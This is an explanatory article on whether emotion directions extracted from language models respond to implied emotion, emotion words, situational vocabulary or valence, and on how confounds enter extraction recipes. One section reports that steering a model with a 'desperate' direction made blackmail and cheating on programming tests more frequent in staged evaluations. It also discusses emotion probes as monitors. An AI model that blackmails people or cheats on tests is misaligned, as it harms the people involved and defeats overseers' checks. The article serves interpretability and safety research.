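# Do emotion directions in language models track implied emotion, emotion words or sentiment?

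## What is an emotion direction, and what might it respond to?

A language model is a computer program that learns from a very large amount of text to predict what comes next. As it processes a sentence, it computes long lists of numbers, and many properties of the sentence correspond to directions in the space of those numbers. An emotion direction, which some papers call an emotion vector, is a direction that researchers take to stand for one emotion, such as anger or grief.

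The idea grew out of work on sentiment. In *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models*, Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues (2023) found that a single direction largely separates positive from negative text in several small models. In April 2026, Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues published *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model*, in which they extracted directions for 171 emotions from Anthropic's language model Claude Sonnet 4.5. Their study is the reference point for most later work on particular emotions.

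It is easy to compute such a direction but harder to establish what it responds to. A direction labelled "anger" may respond to the anger a situation implies, but it may also respond to the word "furious", words that often occur near anger, or anything unpleasant.

### Tokens, layers and hidden states

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It turns each token into a list of numbers, then revises that list in a series of steps called layers. The list for one token at one layer is called a hidden state or residual-stream activation. *Replicating the Geometry of Emotion Representations in a Base Open-Weights Model* (Hollowell, 2026) examines Gemma 2 27B, an open model from Google with 46 layers and 4,608 numbers in each hidden state. A ten-token sentence therefore produces 460 hidden states, or about 2.1 million numbers.

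At each layer, the model can carry information from earlier tokens into later ones, so the hidden state of a full stop may hold information about the whole sentence before it. Tigges and colleagues found sentiment information at commas, full stops and names, which aren't positive or negative in themselves. So a direction can respond at a token some distance from the words that caused the response. The layer also matters, because according to Sofroniew and colleagues, early layers mostly reflect the emotional charge of individual words, while later layers take the context into account.

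### How researchers extract a direction

Researchers usually find emotion directions by contrastive extraction, which means subtracting hidden states under one condition from hidden states under another. They run texts with emotion labels through the model and record the hidden states at a chosen layer. They average these over the tokens of each text to get one vector per text, then average the vectors of all texts with the same label.

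Khan, Ather and colleagues (2026), in *Do Language Models Feel the Sentiment?*, followed this procedure with 7,417 short texts from GoEmotions, a collection of Reddit comments, and eight labels: joy, love, excitement, gratitude, sadness, anger, fear and disgust. Writing $\mu_e$ for the mean vector of emotion $e$ and $n$ for the number of emotions, they defined the direction as

$$v_e = \mu_e - \frac{1}{n-1}\sum_{k \neq e}\mu_k .$$

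The direction for anger is the mean for anger minus the average of the other seven emotions' means, so it points from that average towards anger.

Sofroniew and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write 12 stories for each combination of 100 topics and 171 emotions. They averaged the hidden states from the 50th token onwards, by which point the emotion should be apparent. Hollowell repeated the procedure on Gemma with new stories and subtracted the mean over all 171 emotions, including the one in question. This makes no practical difference, because the resulting vector points the same way as the one in the formula and is $(n-1)/n$ times as long.

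The subtraction removes whatever the texts for every emotion share on average, such as ordinary grammar or the form of a short story. Any average difference between the anger texts and the rest remains, even if it is unrelated to anger. For example, the direction partly reflects the word "furious" if it occurs more often in the anger texts, and the topic of money if more of those texts are about money.

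Valence, meaning how positive or negative an emotion or text is, enters in the same way. Suppose that each positive emotion in Khan and colleagues' set has valence +1 and each negative one −1. Anger has valence −1, and the seven other emotions, four positive and three negative, average +1/7, so the subtraction leaves −8/7. The directions for sadness, fear and disgust have the same negative component. Real emotions are less uniform than this, but directions computed this way from any set that mixes pleasant and unpleasant emotions should still share some valence component.

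Sofroniew and colleagues found that activity along their raw directions sometimes followed features unrelated to emotion. To address this, they used neutral-component removal, which means computing the main axes along which hidden states vary on emotionally neutral transcripts and deleting those axes from every direction. This works well for differences that also occur in neutral text, but much less well for differences that occur mainly in emotional text, such as whether the word "furious" appears.

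### Projection scores, linear probes and AUROC

To measure how strongly a direction is active on a new text, researchers compute a projection score. They scale the direction to length one and take its dot product with the hidden state $h$, or with the average of the text's hidden states:

$$s_e = \frac{h \cdot v_e}{\lVert v_e \rVert}.$$

If each hidden state had only two numbers, a direction of (0.8, 0.6) would give the hidden state (2, 1) a score of 0.8 × 2 + 0.6 × 1 = 2.2, and the hidden state (−1, 1) a score of −0.2. A single score means little by itself, so researchers compare the scores of different texts on the same direction, or of the same text on different directions.

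A linear probe is a simple classifier trained to predict a label, such as "angry" or "not angry", from hidden states. Its weights also define a direction, which may be very close to the contrastive one. Tigges and colleagues used both methods to find sentiment directions in the first layer of GPT-2, a small model, and the two directions had a cosine similarity of 99.1 percent, where 100 percent means they are identical. The terms overlap in practice, and Sofroniew and colleagues use "emotion probe" for a projection onto one of their contrastive directions.

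Many studies report the result as an AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores above a randomly chosen negative one. With 20 angry texts and 20 others there are 400 pairs, and if the angry text scores higher in 360 of them, the AUROC is 0.9. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1. An AUROC measures how well the scores separate the two groups, but it doesn't show which difference between the groups the direction responds to. A direction that responds to a single word can reach 1 if every angry text contains that word and none of the others do.

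### Four accounts of what a direction responds to

The simplest possibility is that an emotion direction might respond to emotion words, which are words that name an emotion, or their close synonyms, such as "furious" or "grief". *AIPsy-Affect* (Keeman, 2026) illustrates the problem with the sentence "I am furious". If a probe separates this sentence from a neutral one, the model may represent anger or only the word "furious".

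Hollowell looked at documents that contained a direction's emotion word and found that the strongest response fell on that word only 6.1 percent of the time. This rules out only a crude version of this account, in which the direction responds to the word itself and nowhere else. Later tokens can carry information about earlier ones, so a direction that depends entirely on "furious" might still peak at the full stop after it.

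The direction might instead respond to situational vocabulary, meaning words that name no emotion but often occur near one, such as "urn" for grief or "eviction" for desperation. Barenholtz (2026) points out in *World Properties without World Models* that stories about grief share vocabulary even when the word "grief" never appears. Learning to predict the next token encourages a model to use such regularities, so it may end up with similar hidden states for texts whose words occur in similar contexts. We could then read the correct emotion from those hidden states even if the model had not inferred how anyone in the story feels. This account is harder to rule out than the emotion-word account because deleting the emotion words leaves the situational vocabulary in place.

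On the valence account, an anger direction mostly responds to negative text in general. Two results give good reason to take this account seriously. Sofroniew and colleagues found that the main axis along which their 171 directions differ accounts for 26 percent of the variance and correlates at 0.81 with human ratings of how pleasant the emotions are. Hollowell obtained 26.7 percent and 0.72 on Gemma. In both cases, about three quarters of the variance lies outside this axis. Part of it is arousal, the scale from calm to agitated, and part may distinguish emotions that are equally unpleasant and equally intense.

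The remaining account, which the name suggests, is that an emotion direction responds to the emotion the text as a whole conveys, whether through an emotion word or through the situation and behaviour alone. Sofroniew and colleagues favour this account and interpret their directions as encoding "the broad concept of a particular emotion". A model uses such a concept to process text about anyone, including fictional characters, users and the assistant. None of the four accounts implies that the model feels the emotion, and neither Sofroniew and colleagues nor Khan and colleagues claim that it does.

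The accounts can also be true together. Suppose that an anger direction is the sum of a part for emotion words, a part for situational vocabulary, a part for valence and a part for implied anger. Because a dot product distributes over a sum, the projection score is, up to a common scale, the sum of four smaller scores:

$$h \cdot v = h \cdot v_{\text{word}} + h \cdot v_{\text{situation}} + h \cdot v_{\text{valence}} + h \cdot v_{\text{implied}} .$$

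An experimenter can measure only the total, so most of the work on this question consists of finding texts where some of the parts should be large and the others small. The proportions may also change from layer to layer, so a direction in an early layer might fit the emotion-word account while its counterpart in a later layer does not.

### Topic and narrative richness

Two other explanations have nothing to do with emotion but can still produce impressive results. The first is topic. If most of the anger texts describe financial betrayal and most of the grief texts describe funerals, a direction that responds to money may be mistaken for an anger direction. Keeman therefore wrote scenarios for eight emotions in each of six kinds of situation, including financial betrayal, medical failure and inheritance. This makes it possible to tell whether a direction responds to anger across situations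 or to financial betrayal regardless of emotion.

An emotion direction might also respond to narrative richness. Emotional scenes tend to be vivid and full of physical detail, whereas neutral control sentences are often flat, so a probe that separates them might be responding to the quality of the description. To check this, Keeman wrote 48 vivid narratives without human stakes, for example about a lathe machining brass or a vessel in coastal waters. In the earlier paper *Whether, Not Which* (Keeman, 2026), emotional scenarios scored 0.999 on a probe for emotional content and vivid neutral narratives scored 0.04, so richness does not explain that probe's success. But the probe separated emotional from neutral text in general, and a direction for one particular emotion needs its own check.

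### Five test texts for an "anger" direction

The differences between the accounts are easiest to see in an example. Suppose that someone has extracted an anger direction and computes its projection score on five short texts:

1. "She was furious."
2. A man finds his brother's signature on the withdrawals that have emptied his daughter's college fund. The text contains no emotion word.
3. "'Furious' has seven letters."
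4. A man looks through a routine bank statement and finds the balance he expected.
5. A kitchen table stands set for two, with one plate untouched; across from it are a man's photograph and a small urn. Again there is no emotion word.

The college-fund scene comes from Keeman's *AIPsy-Affect* and the bereavement scene from *Whether, Not Which*. Each row of the table gives the scores to expect if only that account were true. "High" means clearly above the score of an unremarkable text. The topic row assumes that the texts used to derive the direction were often about money.

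| What the direction responds to | "She was furious." | College fund | "'Furious' has seven letters." | Bank statement | Bereavement |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Emotion words | high | low | high | low | low |
| Situational vocabulary | high | high | high | low | low |
| Valence | high | high | high if single words set the score, otherwise low | low | high |
| Implied emotion | high | high | low | low | low |
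| Topic (money) | low | high | low | high | low |
| Narrative richness | low | high | low | low | high |

"Furious" is an emotion word, not situational vocabulary, but it occurs in the same contexts as the words that accompany anger, so a direction built on such associations would respond to it too. The bereavement scene scores low for anger in the situational vocabulary row because the urn and the untouched plate are associated with grief. Under the valence account, the sentence about spelling could score high or low, because it contains a word with a strong negative charge (lexical sentiment) but reports nothing bad.

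A common way to test an emotion direction is to compare texts like "She was furious" with texts like the bank statement. Under all four accounts, the first kind scores high and the second scores low. The comparison can show that the direction responds to something connected with anger, and it is evidence that topic and richness don't fully explain the score, but it can't distinguish between the four accounts. A thousand more pairs like these would make the estimate more precise but still wouldn't show which account is right.

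Comparing the college fund with the bank statement is more informative. Both texts are about money and neither has an emotion word, so a clear difference in their scores counts against the emotion-word and topic accounts. It counts against richness only if the two texts are equally detailed. The bereavement scene helps test for valence because it is as unpleasant as the college-fund scene but implies grief. A direction that scores it just as high is not specific to anger.

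Situational vocabulary and implied emotion are the hardest pair to separate. Their rows differ only at the sentence about spelling, and that difference is weak evidence because "seven" and "letters" might weaken the associations of "furious" enough to produce a low score even if the direction responds to situational vocabulary. The college-fund scene does not help, because words about withdrawals and an empty account might accompany anger in the training text. Separating the two accounts requires either measuring how much word associations alone can account for, or comparing texts that have nearly the same words but different meanings.

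Actual results will rarely match any single row. A direction that responds equally to emotion words and implied anger would give "She was furious" the highest score and the college fund and spelling sentences intermediate scores.

### Why the difference matters

Sofroniew and colleagues suggest monitoring emotion directions while a model is in use, so that strong activity along a direction for desperation or anger could trigger closer scrutiny of its outputs or a review by a human. They also report that steering the model with the "desperate" direction, by adding it to the hidden states as the model runs, made blackmail and cheating on programming tests more frequent in staged evaluations. In its summary for general readers, *Emotion concepts and their function in a large language model* (2026), Anthropic writes that describing a model as acting "desperate" points at "a specific, measurable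 pattern of neural activity".

The pattern can be measured under every account, but the word "desperate" fits it much better under some than under others. The proposal needs a direction that responds to the implied emotion. If the direction responds to emotion words instead, a monitor would raise an alarm whenever the model processed a novel with a desperate character, and might miss a case where the model ran out of options on a task and described this in neutral technical language. A direction for situational vocabulary would respond to eviction notices and deadlines even when they distressed nobody. A direction for valence would respond to any bad news, so it could not distinguish a hopeless situation from a merely sad one.

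Anthropic has also used readings of this kind in its assessments of model welfare, where it considers whether a model might have interests of its own. Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Fable and Mythos* that the main finding from emotion probes on Claude Mythos 5 was that the model presented as happier, with higher readings for joy and tranquillity. On the valence account, both readings could have risen because the hidden states had become more positive.

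The same uncertainty affects claims about changing a model. Keeman argues that when steering a model with a "desperate" direction increases cheating, the intervention may be acting on a representation of desperation, on words associated with "desperate", or on both. A developer who wanted to reduce cheating by suppressing the direction would need to know which, because suppressing it might address a cause of the cheating if it represents desperation, but might change little more than the model's vocabulary if it only captures word associations.

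## Where does the emotion word enter when a direction is extracted?

Contrastive extraction keeps whatever differs between the conditions, so an emotion word that differs between them leaves a trace in the direction, however carefully the researchers chose the other words. The word may appear in the text itself, in a question about the text, or in an instruction to the model. The model may also be about to produce it as an answer at the token where the researchers record the hidden state. Several papers describe their texts as free of emotion words, but this is only reassuring if the rest of the prompt is free of them too.

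### Self-reports and Reddit comments

Some labelled text comes from people describing their own experiences. *Mechanistic Interpretability of Emotion Inference in Large Language Models* (Tak, Banayeeanzade et al., 2025) used crowd-enVENT, a collection of more than 6,500 short descriptions. Its compilers asked online workers to describe an event that had made them feel a particular emotion, and used that emotion as the label. For example, "I baked a delicious strawberry cobbler" is labelled pride, and "A housemate came at me with a knife" is labelled fear.

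Neither sentence names its emotion, but Tak and colleagues do not report how many of the others do. According to *Assessing the Reliability and Validity of GPT-4 in Annotating Emotion Appraisal Ratings* (2025), five readers guessed the emotion behind each of 1,200 descriptions. Tak and colleagues put the accuracy of such guesses at about 50 percent, compared with about 7 percent by chance. Readers should do much better than that if most descriptions name the emotion, so this is indirect evidence that most do not.

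However, this inference assumes that the readers saw the full text. *Crowdsourcing and Validating Event-focused Emotion Corpora for German and English* (2019) describes an earlier collection of the same kind, in which readers saw the descriptions with the emotion word removed. If crowd-enVENT's readers did too, their mistakes are no evidence of how often the original descriptions name the emotion. Searching those descriptions for the 13 labels and their synonyms would show this directly.

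The prompt is a bigger problem than the descriptions because it leads the model to answer with an emotion word. Tak and colleagues' main prompt asks for the inferred emotion and gives two solved examples, "My first child was born" with the answer "joy" and "My dog died last week" with the answer "sadness". The description follows, and the prompt ends with "Answer:". They trained linear probes on the hidden state of this last token, from which the model predicts the emotion word. The words "joy" and "sadness" in the examples don't cause this problem, because they are the same for every description.

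Tak and colleagues wanted to study cases where the model performs the task correctly, so they kept only the descriptions for which it gave the writer's own label the highest score among the 13. This left at least 2,700 descriptions for each model. In all of them, the emotion of the text matches the word the model would choose as its answer. A probe for anger could therefore reach the same accuracy by detecting either that the text implies anger or that "anger" is the best available answer.

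Tak and colleagues ran a control that helps test whether the middle layers only prepare the next word. They replaced the question about emotion with one about the first word of the text, and used activation patching, which means copying hidden states or other internal activity from one run of the model into another. In Llama 3.2 1B, a small open model from Meta with 16 layers, patching the attention components changed the emotion label mainly in layers 9 to 11, whereas the first-word task depended most on the final layers. If the middle layers only prepared the next word, we would expect both tasks to depend on them, so the control is some evidence that these layers do more than that. It isn't conclusive, because copying a word is much simpler than choosing a label, and the model may select "anger" in the middle layers but copy the first word only in later ones. The results were similar with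 four different prompts, but all four end with "Answer:", so the middle layers could still be preparing the next word in each case.

Khan and colleagues extract directions from the Reddit comments in GoEmotions without relying on a label that the model is about to produce. But nobody asked the commenters to avoid emotion words, which is why Barenholtz compared the comments with stories written under a ban on such words. A comment that expresses gratitude will often contain "thanks", and one that expresses love may well contain "love". The gratitude direction could therefore depend heavily on a single word, while the disgust direction might depend much less on "disgusting". Only a count of these words under each label would show how much the directions differ.

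Using a model to enlarge a collection of comments can introduce more emotion words. For *Decoding Emotion in the Deep*, Zhang and Zhong (2025) had Qwen3-32B, an open model from Alibaba, label Reddit comments, rewrite neutral ones to convey an emotion, and compose new ones. The requests to rewrite or compose named the emotion and its intensity and did not forbid emotion words. Of the 29,990 examples of fear, 6,794 are original comments. The model wrote or rewrote the other 77 percent after receiving the word "fear".

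Zhang and Zhong report that probes applied before the first layer scored 14 percent, which is chance for seven categories. They recorded only the last token of each comment, and before the first layer that token holds no information about the words before it, so the result doesn't show whether individual words matter.

### Scenarios inside a template that names the emotion

Researchers used scenarios without emotion words before the recent work on Claude. In *Representation Engineering* (2023), Zou and colleagues looked for directions representing many concepts, including truthfulness, power and six emotions. For the emotions, they had OpenAI's GPT-4 write more than 1,200 short scenarios without any keyword that would reveal the emotion. Their published examples follow this rule, including "Someone parks their car blocking your driveway" for anger and "Finding a worm in your apple" for disgust.

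When they ran the scenarios through a 13-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 and plotted the hidden states, clusters for the six emotions formed gradually over the layers. To extract the directions, however, they placed each scenario, which has no emotion word of its own, in a template that names the emotion. The template for anger begins with an instruction to consider the anger in the following scenario, then gives the scenario, and stops where the model's reply would begin.

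The subtraction deals with part of this. In their general method, Zou and colleagues take two scenarios $s_1$ and $s_2$ in the same template, subtract the hidden states at the last token, and scale the difference to length one:

$$d = \frac{h(s_1) - h(s_2)}{\lVert h(s_1) - h(s_2) \rVert}.$$

They repeat this for many pairs. The direction is the first principal component of the differences, the line along which the differences vary most. Both prompts in a pair contain the word "anger", so subtracting one from the other cancels the part of the word's effect that doesn't depend on the scenario.

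The word may also have an effect that depends on the scenario, and subtracting one hidden state from the other does not remove it. Given the word "anger" and a blocked driveway, the model may be preparing a reply about how infuriating this is. Given the same word and a worm in an apple, it may be preparing to write that the scenario is more disgusting than anger-inducing. The difference between the two hidden states could then reflect the words of the coming reply as well as the model's estimate of how much anger each scenario implies. Tak and colleagues' prompt has a similar problem, but the problem is probably less severe here because this template does not require a one-word label.

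The way texts are paired can also cause problems. By default, Zou and colleagues pair texts at random and use labels only to decide which end of the direction counts as "more". If the pairs mix pleasant and unpleasant scenarios, valence may vary more than anything else, and an "anger" direction might mainly track negative valence. They describe a similar failure in their question-answering experiments, where the first component sometimes picked up superficial features of a small random sample.

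### An emotion requested in the instruction

In *Do LLMs "Feel"?*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2025) wanted to find the parts of a model that produce emotional writing. They had GPT-4o-mini write 160 everyday scenarios, each with a positive, a neutral and a negative outcome, and told it not to use explicit emotion words in the outcomes. In one of the 480 texts, someone organises a brainstorming session for a product launch, and the team's ideas become the basis of a successful plan.

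They ran each text through Llama 3.2 3B six times, with a different instruction each time. One instruction was "Always reply in anger", and the others replaced "anger" with sadness, happiness, fear, surprise or disgust. For each text, they recorded the hidden state at the last token of each prompt and subtracted the mean of the six states from each one. They then averaged the results for each emotion over all texts.

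The instruction is the only part of the model's input that differs between the six runs. In the six prompts about the brainstorming session, only the emotion word changes. That word could therefore cause differences in internal activity, even though the texts contain no emotion words. The lay summary of *Do LLMs “Feel”?* for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning is wrong to conclude from the absence of emotion words in the texts that these differences "can only be attributed to the emotion mechanism itself".

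We can see what happens by writing the hidden state for text $x$ and emotion $e$ as a sum of three parts. Let $c(x)$ be the contribution of the text, $w(e)$ the contribution of the emotion word in the instruction, and $m(e)$ the contribution of whatever the model does to prepare an emotional reply:

$$h(x,e) = c(x) + w(e) + m(e).$$

Subtracting the mean over the six emotions gives

$$h(x,e) - \bar h(x) = \big(w(e) - \bar w\big) + \big(m(e) - \bar m\big).$$

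The text drops out, but the emotion word and the emotion mechanism both remain. Averaging over 480 texts doesn't remove the word, because "anger" is in the instruction for all of them. The design therefore controls very well for the content of the text but not at all for the emotion word. In a real model the parts may interact, which makes the word and the mechanism harder to separate.

Wang and colleagues' results for the first of the model's 28 layers suggest that this matters in practice. After the subtraction, a linear probe at that layer already separates the six emotions perfectly, with an F1 score of 1.0. (F1 combines the share of cases a classifier finds with the share of its guesses that are right.) The last token of the prompt is the same in all six runs, so the information must come from the instruction. One layer is enough to carry information about a word to a later token, but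 it seems far less likely to be enough to work out how an angry person would respond to a successful brainstorming session.

This does not show that the directions in later layers also depend on the word. From layer 9 onwards, distinct clusters appear even without the subtraction, and by layer 12 anger lies close to disgust and sadness close to fear. Wang and colleagues point out that this arrangement agrees with human intuition, but the words "anger" and "disgust" are also related in meaning, so we would expect it whichever part dominated. Adding the directions to the hidden states without the instruction produced the intended emotion in 91 percent of test replies. This shows that the directions affect the output, but not which part is responsible.

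Varying the instruction could separate the effect of the emotion word from that of the emotion mechanism. One instruction could ask the model to reply like someone whose bicycle has just disappeared for the third time, which asks for anger without naming it. Another, such as "Do not reply in anger", contains the word but asks for something else. A direction that reflects the emotion mechanism should respond strongly to the first instruction and much less to the second.

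Wang and colleagues' directions also differ from the others because they concern the emotion that the model is told to express. Every text appears with all six instructions, so even a successful product launch appears with the instruction to reply in anger. Any emotion that the text implies is part of $c(x)$, so the subtraction removes it. The directions may still respond to implied emotion if the model uses the same direction to understand and express an emotion, but this needs a separate test.

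### Stories by a writer who may not use the word

Sofroniew and colleagues put the emotion word one step further from the extraction. Claude Sonnet 4.5 first writes stories from prompts that name an emotion and a topic. In a separate stage, the researchers record the same model's hidden states on the finished stories.

The prompt tells the writer never to use the emotion word or any direct synonym, and to convey the emotion through actions, physical sensations, dialogue, thoughts and the situation. The authors read ten stories for each of 30 emotions to check that the intended emotion was present, and published five stories for each of 12 emotions. The published stories mostly follow the rule, but one for "calm" describes a man's posture as "relaxed", which is close to a synonym and is itself one of the 171 emotions. A story for "nervous" describes a speaker as "exasperated", which is also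 on the list. The rule allows this because it covers only the story's own emotion. Such words should have little effect on an average over 1,200 stories per emotion unless they are common.

The samples also contain stock descriptions. In four of the five stories for "surprised", someone's mouth falls open or jaw goes slack. In four of the five for "calm", something is "steady" or "even", such as a voice, a person's breathing or the strokes of a kitchen knife. Two of the five "nervous" characters wipe their palms on their jeans. These descriptions don't name an emotion, but they differ between emotions, so the subtraction keeps them. A surprise direction extracted from such stories may therefore partly represent open mouths.

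Using the same 100 topics for every emotion cancels the average effect of topic, but not the effect of circumstances the writer adds to make an emotion believable. One topic is about finding a grandmother's engagement ring in a pawn shop. In the "desperate" version, the man who finds it is there to sell his belongings because his rent check has bounced. The pawn shop is part of the topic and would also appear in the "calm" version, but the writer added the bounced check to make the desperation believable.

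Even the control for topic depends on having enough stories. *Where Do Models Find Happiness?* (2026) used stories written by two small open models under a similar ban. It had the same 171 emotions and 100 topics, but only nine stories per emotion from each model. Each model's stories about an emotion can therefore cover at most nine topics, and the subtraction may leave large topic differences between emotions.

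Sofroniew and colleagues acknowledge that their vectors are "likely still afflicted by some dataset confounds". *Functional Emotions or Situational Contexts?* (2026) quotes their warning that details of the settings used to elicit an emotion may partially confound the vectors. It argues that this warning is an understatement and that the method cannot distinguish representations of emotions from representations of situations that correlate with them. As a criticism of the extraction, this seems right to me in substance, because the writer's prompt lists the situation as one way to convey the emotion, so situations are bound to differ between emotions. This does not show that the directions represent only situations, since tests on other texts may still distinguish the two.

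The ban can't settle the question either, because Barenholtz found that static word vectors, which stay the same for a word in every sentence, can distinguish emotions in stories written under it. Using a single writer is another limitation. Hollowell, who also had Claude Sonnet 4.5 write the stories for the replication on Gemma, cautions that the results describe how Gemma represents emotion as Claude portrays it in fiction, not emotion in naturally occurring text.

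### Averaging and neutral-component removal

Two later steps in Sofroniew and colleagues' recipe are also meant to keep irrelevant material out. Starting the average at the 50th token leaves out much of the scene-setting, but the average still includes every later token, whether or not it relates to the emotion. When the researchers applied the finished directions to the original stories, activity was generally strongest on the passages that express the emotion or allow a reader to infer it. This is evidence that the directions don't respond to the style or topic of the whole story. It's weaker evidence that they don't respond to mentions of sweaty palms, because those occur in the same passages.

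Neutral-component removal is needed because even a small overlap between an emotion direction and a large unrelated source of variation can distort the projection score. Suppose an emotion direction of length one has a component of 0.1 along an axis for computer code, and hidden states vary by 50 units either way along that axis. The score then rises or falls by 5 depending on how much the text looks like code, which could easily hide a change of 2 or 3 due to emotion.

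To find such axes, Sofroniew and colleagues had Claude write dialogues between a person and an AI assistant about programming, facts, practical tasks and similar matters. The prompt banned all emotional content, including pleasantries such as "Great question!". They computed the principal components of the hidden states on these dialogues and kept the largest ones until they explained 50 percent of the variance. If $u_1, \dots, u_k$ are these axes, each of length one, the cleaned direction is

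$$v' = v - \sum_{j=1}^{k} (v \cdot u_j)\, u_j .$$

For example, removing the single axis (1, 0) from the direction (0.8, 0.6) leaves (0, 0.6), so movement along that axis no longer affects the score. The authors report that this step reduced some of the fluctuation from one token to the next, and that their qualitative findings also hold without it.

This step mostly can't remove stock gestures, such as sweaty palms or slack jaws, or emotion words, because neutral dialogues about programming rarely contain them. The same is true of features of fiction that conversations with an assistant lack. Removing more axes wouldn't necessarily help, because some of them might overlap with the emotion itself.

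The table compares the recipes. The last column lists what may remain in a direction besides the emotion, though not every item necessarily has a large effect.

| Recipe | Place of the emotion word | What cancels | What may remain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Event descriptions with a question (Tak and colleagues) | Possibly in the description; also the answer the model is about to give | Fixed wording of the prompt, including the solved examples | The answer word, situational vocabulary, topic, valence |
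| Reddit comments (Khan and colleagues) | In any comment whose writer used it | Whatever comments share on average across emotions | Emotion words, situational vocabulary, topic, valence |
| Scenarios in a template (Zou and colleagues) | In the template, not in the scenario | Any effect of the template that is the same for every scenario | Words of the coming reply, situational vocabulary, valence |
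| Emotion requested in the instruction (Wang and colleagues) | In the instruction, not in the text | The text, including any emotion it implies | The emotion word itself, valence |
| Stories under a word ban (Sofroniew and colleagues) | In the writer's prompt, with occasional near-synonyms in the stories | Average effect of topic, shared story form, main axes of neutral dialogue | Stock gestures, circumstances added by the writer, valence |

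## How is a scenario written to imply an emotion without naming it?

Researchers can test an emotion direction on texts that contain no emotion words, even if the direction comes from texts full of them. They can make these texts by hiding the emotion words in existing writing or by writing new scenarios without them.

### Hiding the emotion word

Troiano, Oberländer and Klinger (2022) built crowd-enVENT, the collection that Tak and colleagues used, and describe it in *Dimensional Modeling of Emotions with Appraisal Theories*. Writers completed a sentence such as "I felt anger when/because…", which left them little need to name the emotion again. Before other people read and judged 1,200 of the descriptions, the researchers replaced any remaining emotion names, including misspellings and synonyms such as "furious", with three dots. Because these readers saw masked text, their mistakes don't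 show how often the original descriptions name the emotion.

The descriptions still contain many words that describe the situation. The most frequent nouns include "spider" and "night" for fear, and "degree" and "award" for pride. *Crowdsourcing and Validating Event-focused Emotion Corpora for German and English* measured how well such words predict the emotion in a similar collection of 1,001 English descriptions covering seven emotions. With the emotion words hidden, a classifier that used only the presence or absence of single words reached an F1 of 47 percent, compared with about 14 percent for guessing. The classifier was trained on an older collection, so its score did not come from quirks of these texts.

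*IEST* (Klinger, De Clercq and colleagues, 2018) describes a competition to predict hidden emotion words in tweets. The organizers collected tweets in which a word such as "angry" or "happy" came directly before "that", "because" or "when", replaced the word with a placeholder, and asked 30 teams which of six emotions it expressed. A simple classifier based on words and word pairs reached an F1 of 60 percent, the best system reached 71 percent, and people who tried 900 of the tweets reached 45 percent. Those 900 tweets were somewhat harder than the full set, but the simple classifier was still right on about 54 percent of them, compared with 47 percent for the people.

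A program that only counts words can therefore beat readers who understand the situation. Klinger and colleagues suggest that the systems picked up patterns in the wording, such as the function words next to the masked word. The masking also left clues. For example, when it replaced only the "happy" in "unhappy", "un" remained in front of the placeholder, and every team correctly labelled several of these tweets as joy. Some tweets also contained a second, unmasked emotion word.

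### Writing scenarios without the word

Writing a scenario without emotion words from the start avoids leaving a gap where a word was removed, which could hint at the emotion. Keeman, a clinical psychologist, followed this principle in writing *AIPsy-Affect*, a set of 480 texts in four groups.

| Group | Number | Composition |
|---|---|---|
| Implicit scenarios | 192 | 8 emotions × 6 kinds of situation × 4 scenarios |
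| Matched neutrals | 192 | One for each implicit scenario |
| Moderate scenarios | 48 | 8 emotions × 3 kinds of situation × 2 scenarios |
| Vivid neutrals | 48 | Detailed narratives without human stakes |

The emotions are rage, terror, grief, loathing, amazement, admiration, ecstasy and vigilance, the intense forms of the psychologist Robert Plutchik's eight primary emotions. The situations cover financial betrayal, medical failure, inheritance, professional violations, caregiving and events witnessed in public. Financial betrayal can imply rage when a trusted person steals, terror when the theft threatens a child's future, or grief when an inheritance is gone. Keeman reversed the outcome for the positive emotions.

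No scenario may contain a word for its own emotion or a close synonym. For rage, the banned words include "furious", "outraged", "livid", "enraged", "seething", "incensed", "fuming" and any other adjective for anger. Variants such as "fury" and "furiously" and phrases such as "lost his temper" are also banned. The writer has to convey rage through what happened and what the character does about it.

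Keeman then checked each scenario against a list of emotion vocabulary. The list combined the NRC Emotion Lexicon, which pairs a large set of words with the emotions people associate with them, and lists of words for Plutchik's emotions. He also ran the texts through VADER, which scores sentiment using a list of positive and negative words, to find emotional adjectives that the first check had missed. He rewrote any text that either check flagged.

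The moderate scenarios describe similar situations with less at stake, more ambiguity or more distance in time. A moderate scenario for rage might describe irritation building up over a working day. If a direction responds to implied anger, it should give intense scenarios higher scores than moderate ones. However, moderate scenarios may also use milder words, so higher scores for intense ones would not by themselves rule out word associations. Keeman judged the intensity by clinical experience, without a numerical scale.

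### The college fund and its neutral twin

To make a matched neutral version of a scenario such as the college-fund scene, Keeman replaced whatever made it emotional with something routine and kept the characters, setting, objects, sentence structure and approximate length.

In the rage version, a man has thrown the papers on the floor. His daughter's fund is empty, and his brother has signed six withdrawals over nine months, each just small enough to avoid a report. The week of the latest withdrawal, the brother sat at the man's table and advised him to save more for her. The man picks up the phone, puts it down and picks it up again.

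In the neutral version, the man has sorted the papers on a table. The fund has grown by four percent, and the account, which his brother co-signed, shows six automatic deposits over nine months. The latest was made in a week when the brothers met for dinner. He picks up his phone to check the account online, then sets it aside and enters the figures in a spreadsheet. The two versions have 82 and 81 words.

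Like the bank statement in the earlier example, this twin controls for money as a topic. It also controls for the people and objects in the scene, but not for all of the wording. "Thrown", "zero" and "withdrawal" appear only in the rage version, and "grown", "deposits" and "spreadsheet" only in the neutral one. A program that ignored word order could learn to use such words to tell the two kinds of text apart.

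A stricter twin could keep the empty fund and the brother's six withdrawals, but explain that each withdrawal paid a term's tuition fees. This would remove the betrayal but keep nearly all the suspicious vocabulary. Writing 192 such twins would be difficult, and some might still imply an emotion, such as pride in the daughter. Without these stricter twins, a difference between a scenario and its twin could reflect the implied emotion, the situational vocabulary or both.

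The matched neutral scenarios also share a bias that can't be seen in any single pair. Keeman consistently replaced threat, loss and wrongdoing with expected events, so a probe could separate emotional scenarios from neutral ones by detecting whether events go as planned. Comparing rage scenarios with grief or loathing scenarios from the same kind of situation avoids this bias.

### Vivid texts without emotion

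The vivid neutrals control for narrative richness. Keeman first tested this control on a smaller scale with the earlier set of 96 scenarios, using 24 vivid narratives about subjects such as watchmaking, canal locks and cave formations. The narratives averaged 105 words, compared with 116 for the emotional scenarios. A probe in Llama 3.2 1B classified none of the 24 as emotional at the layer where it worked best. A description of a salt flat scored highest, at 0.34 on a scale from 0 to 1.

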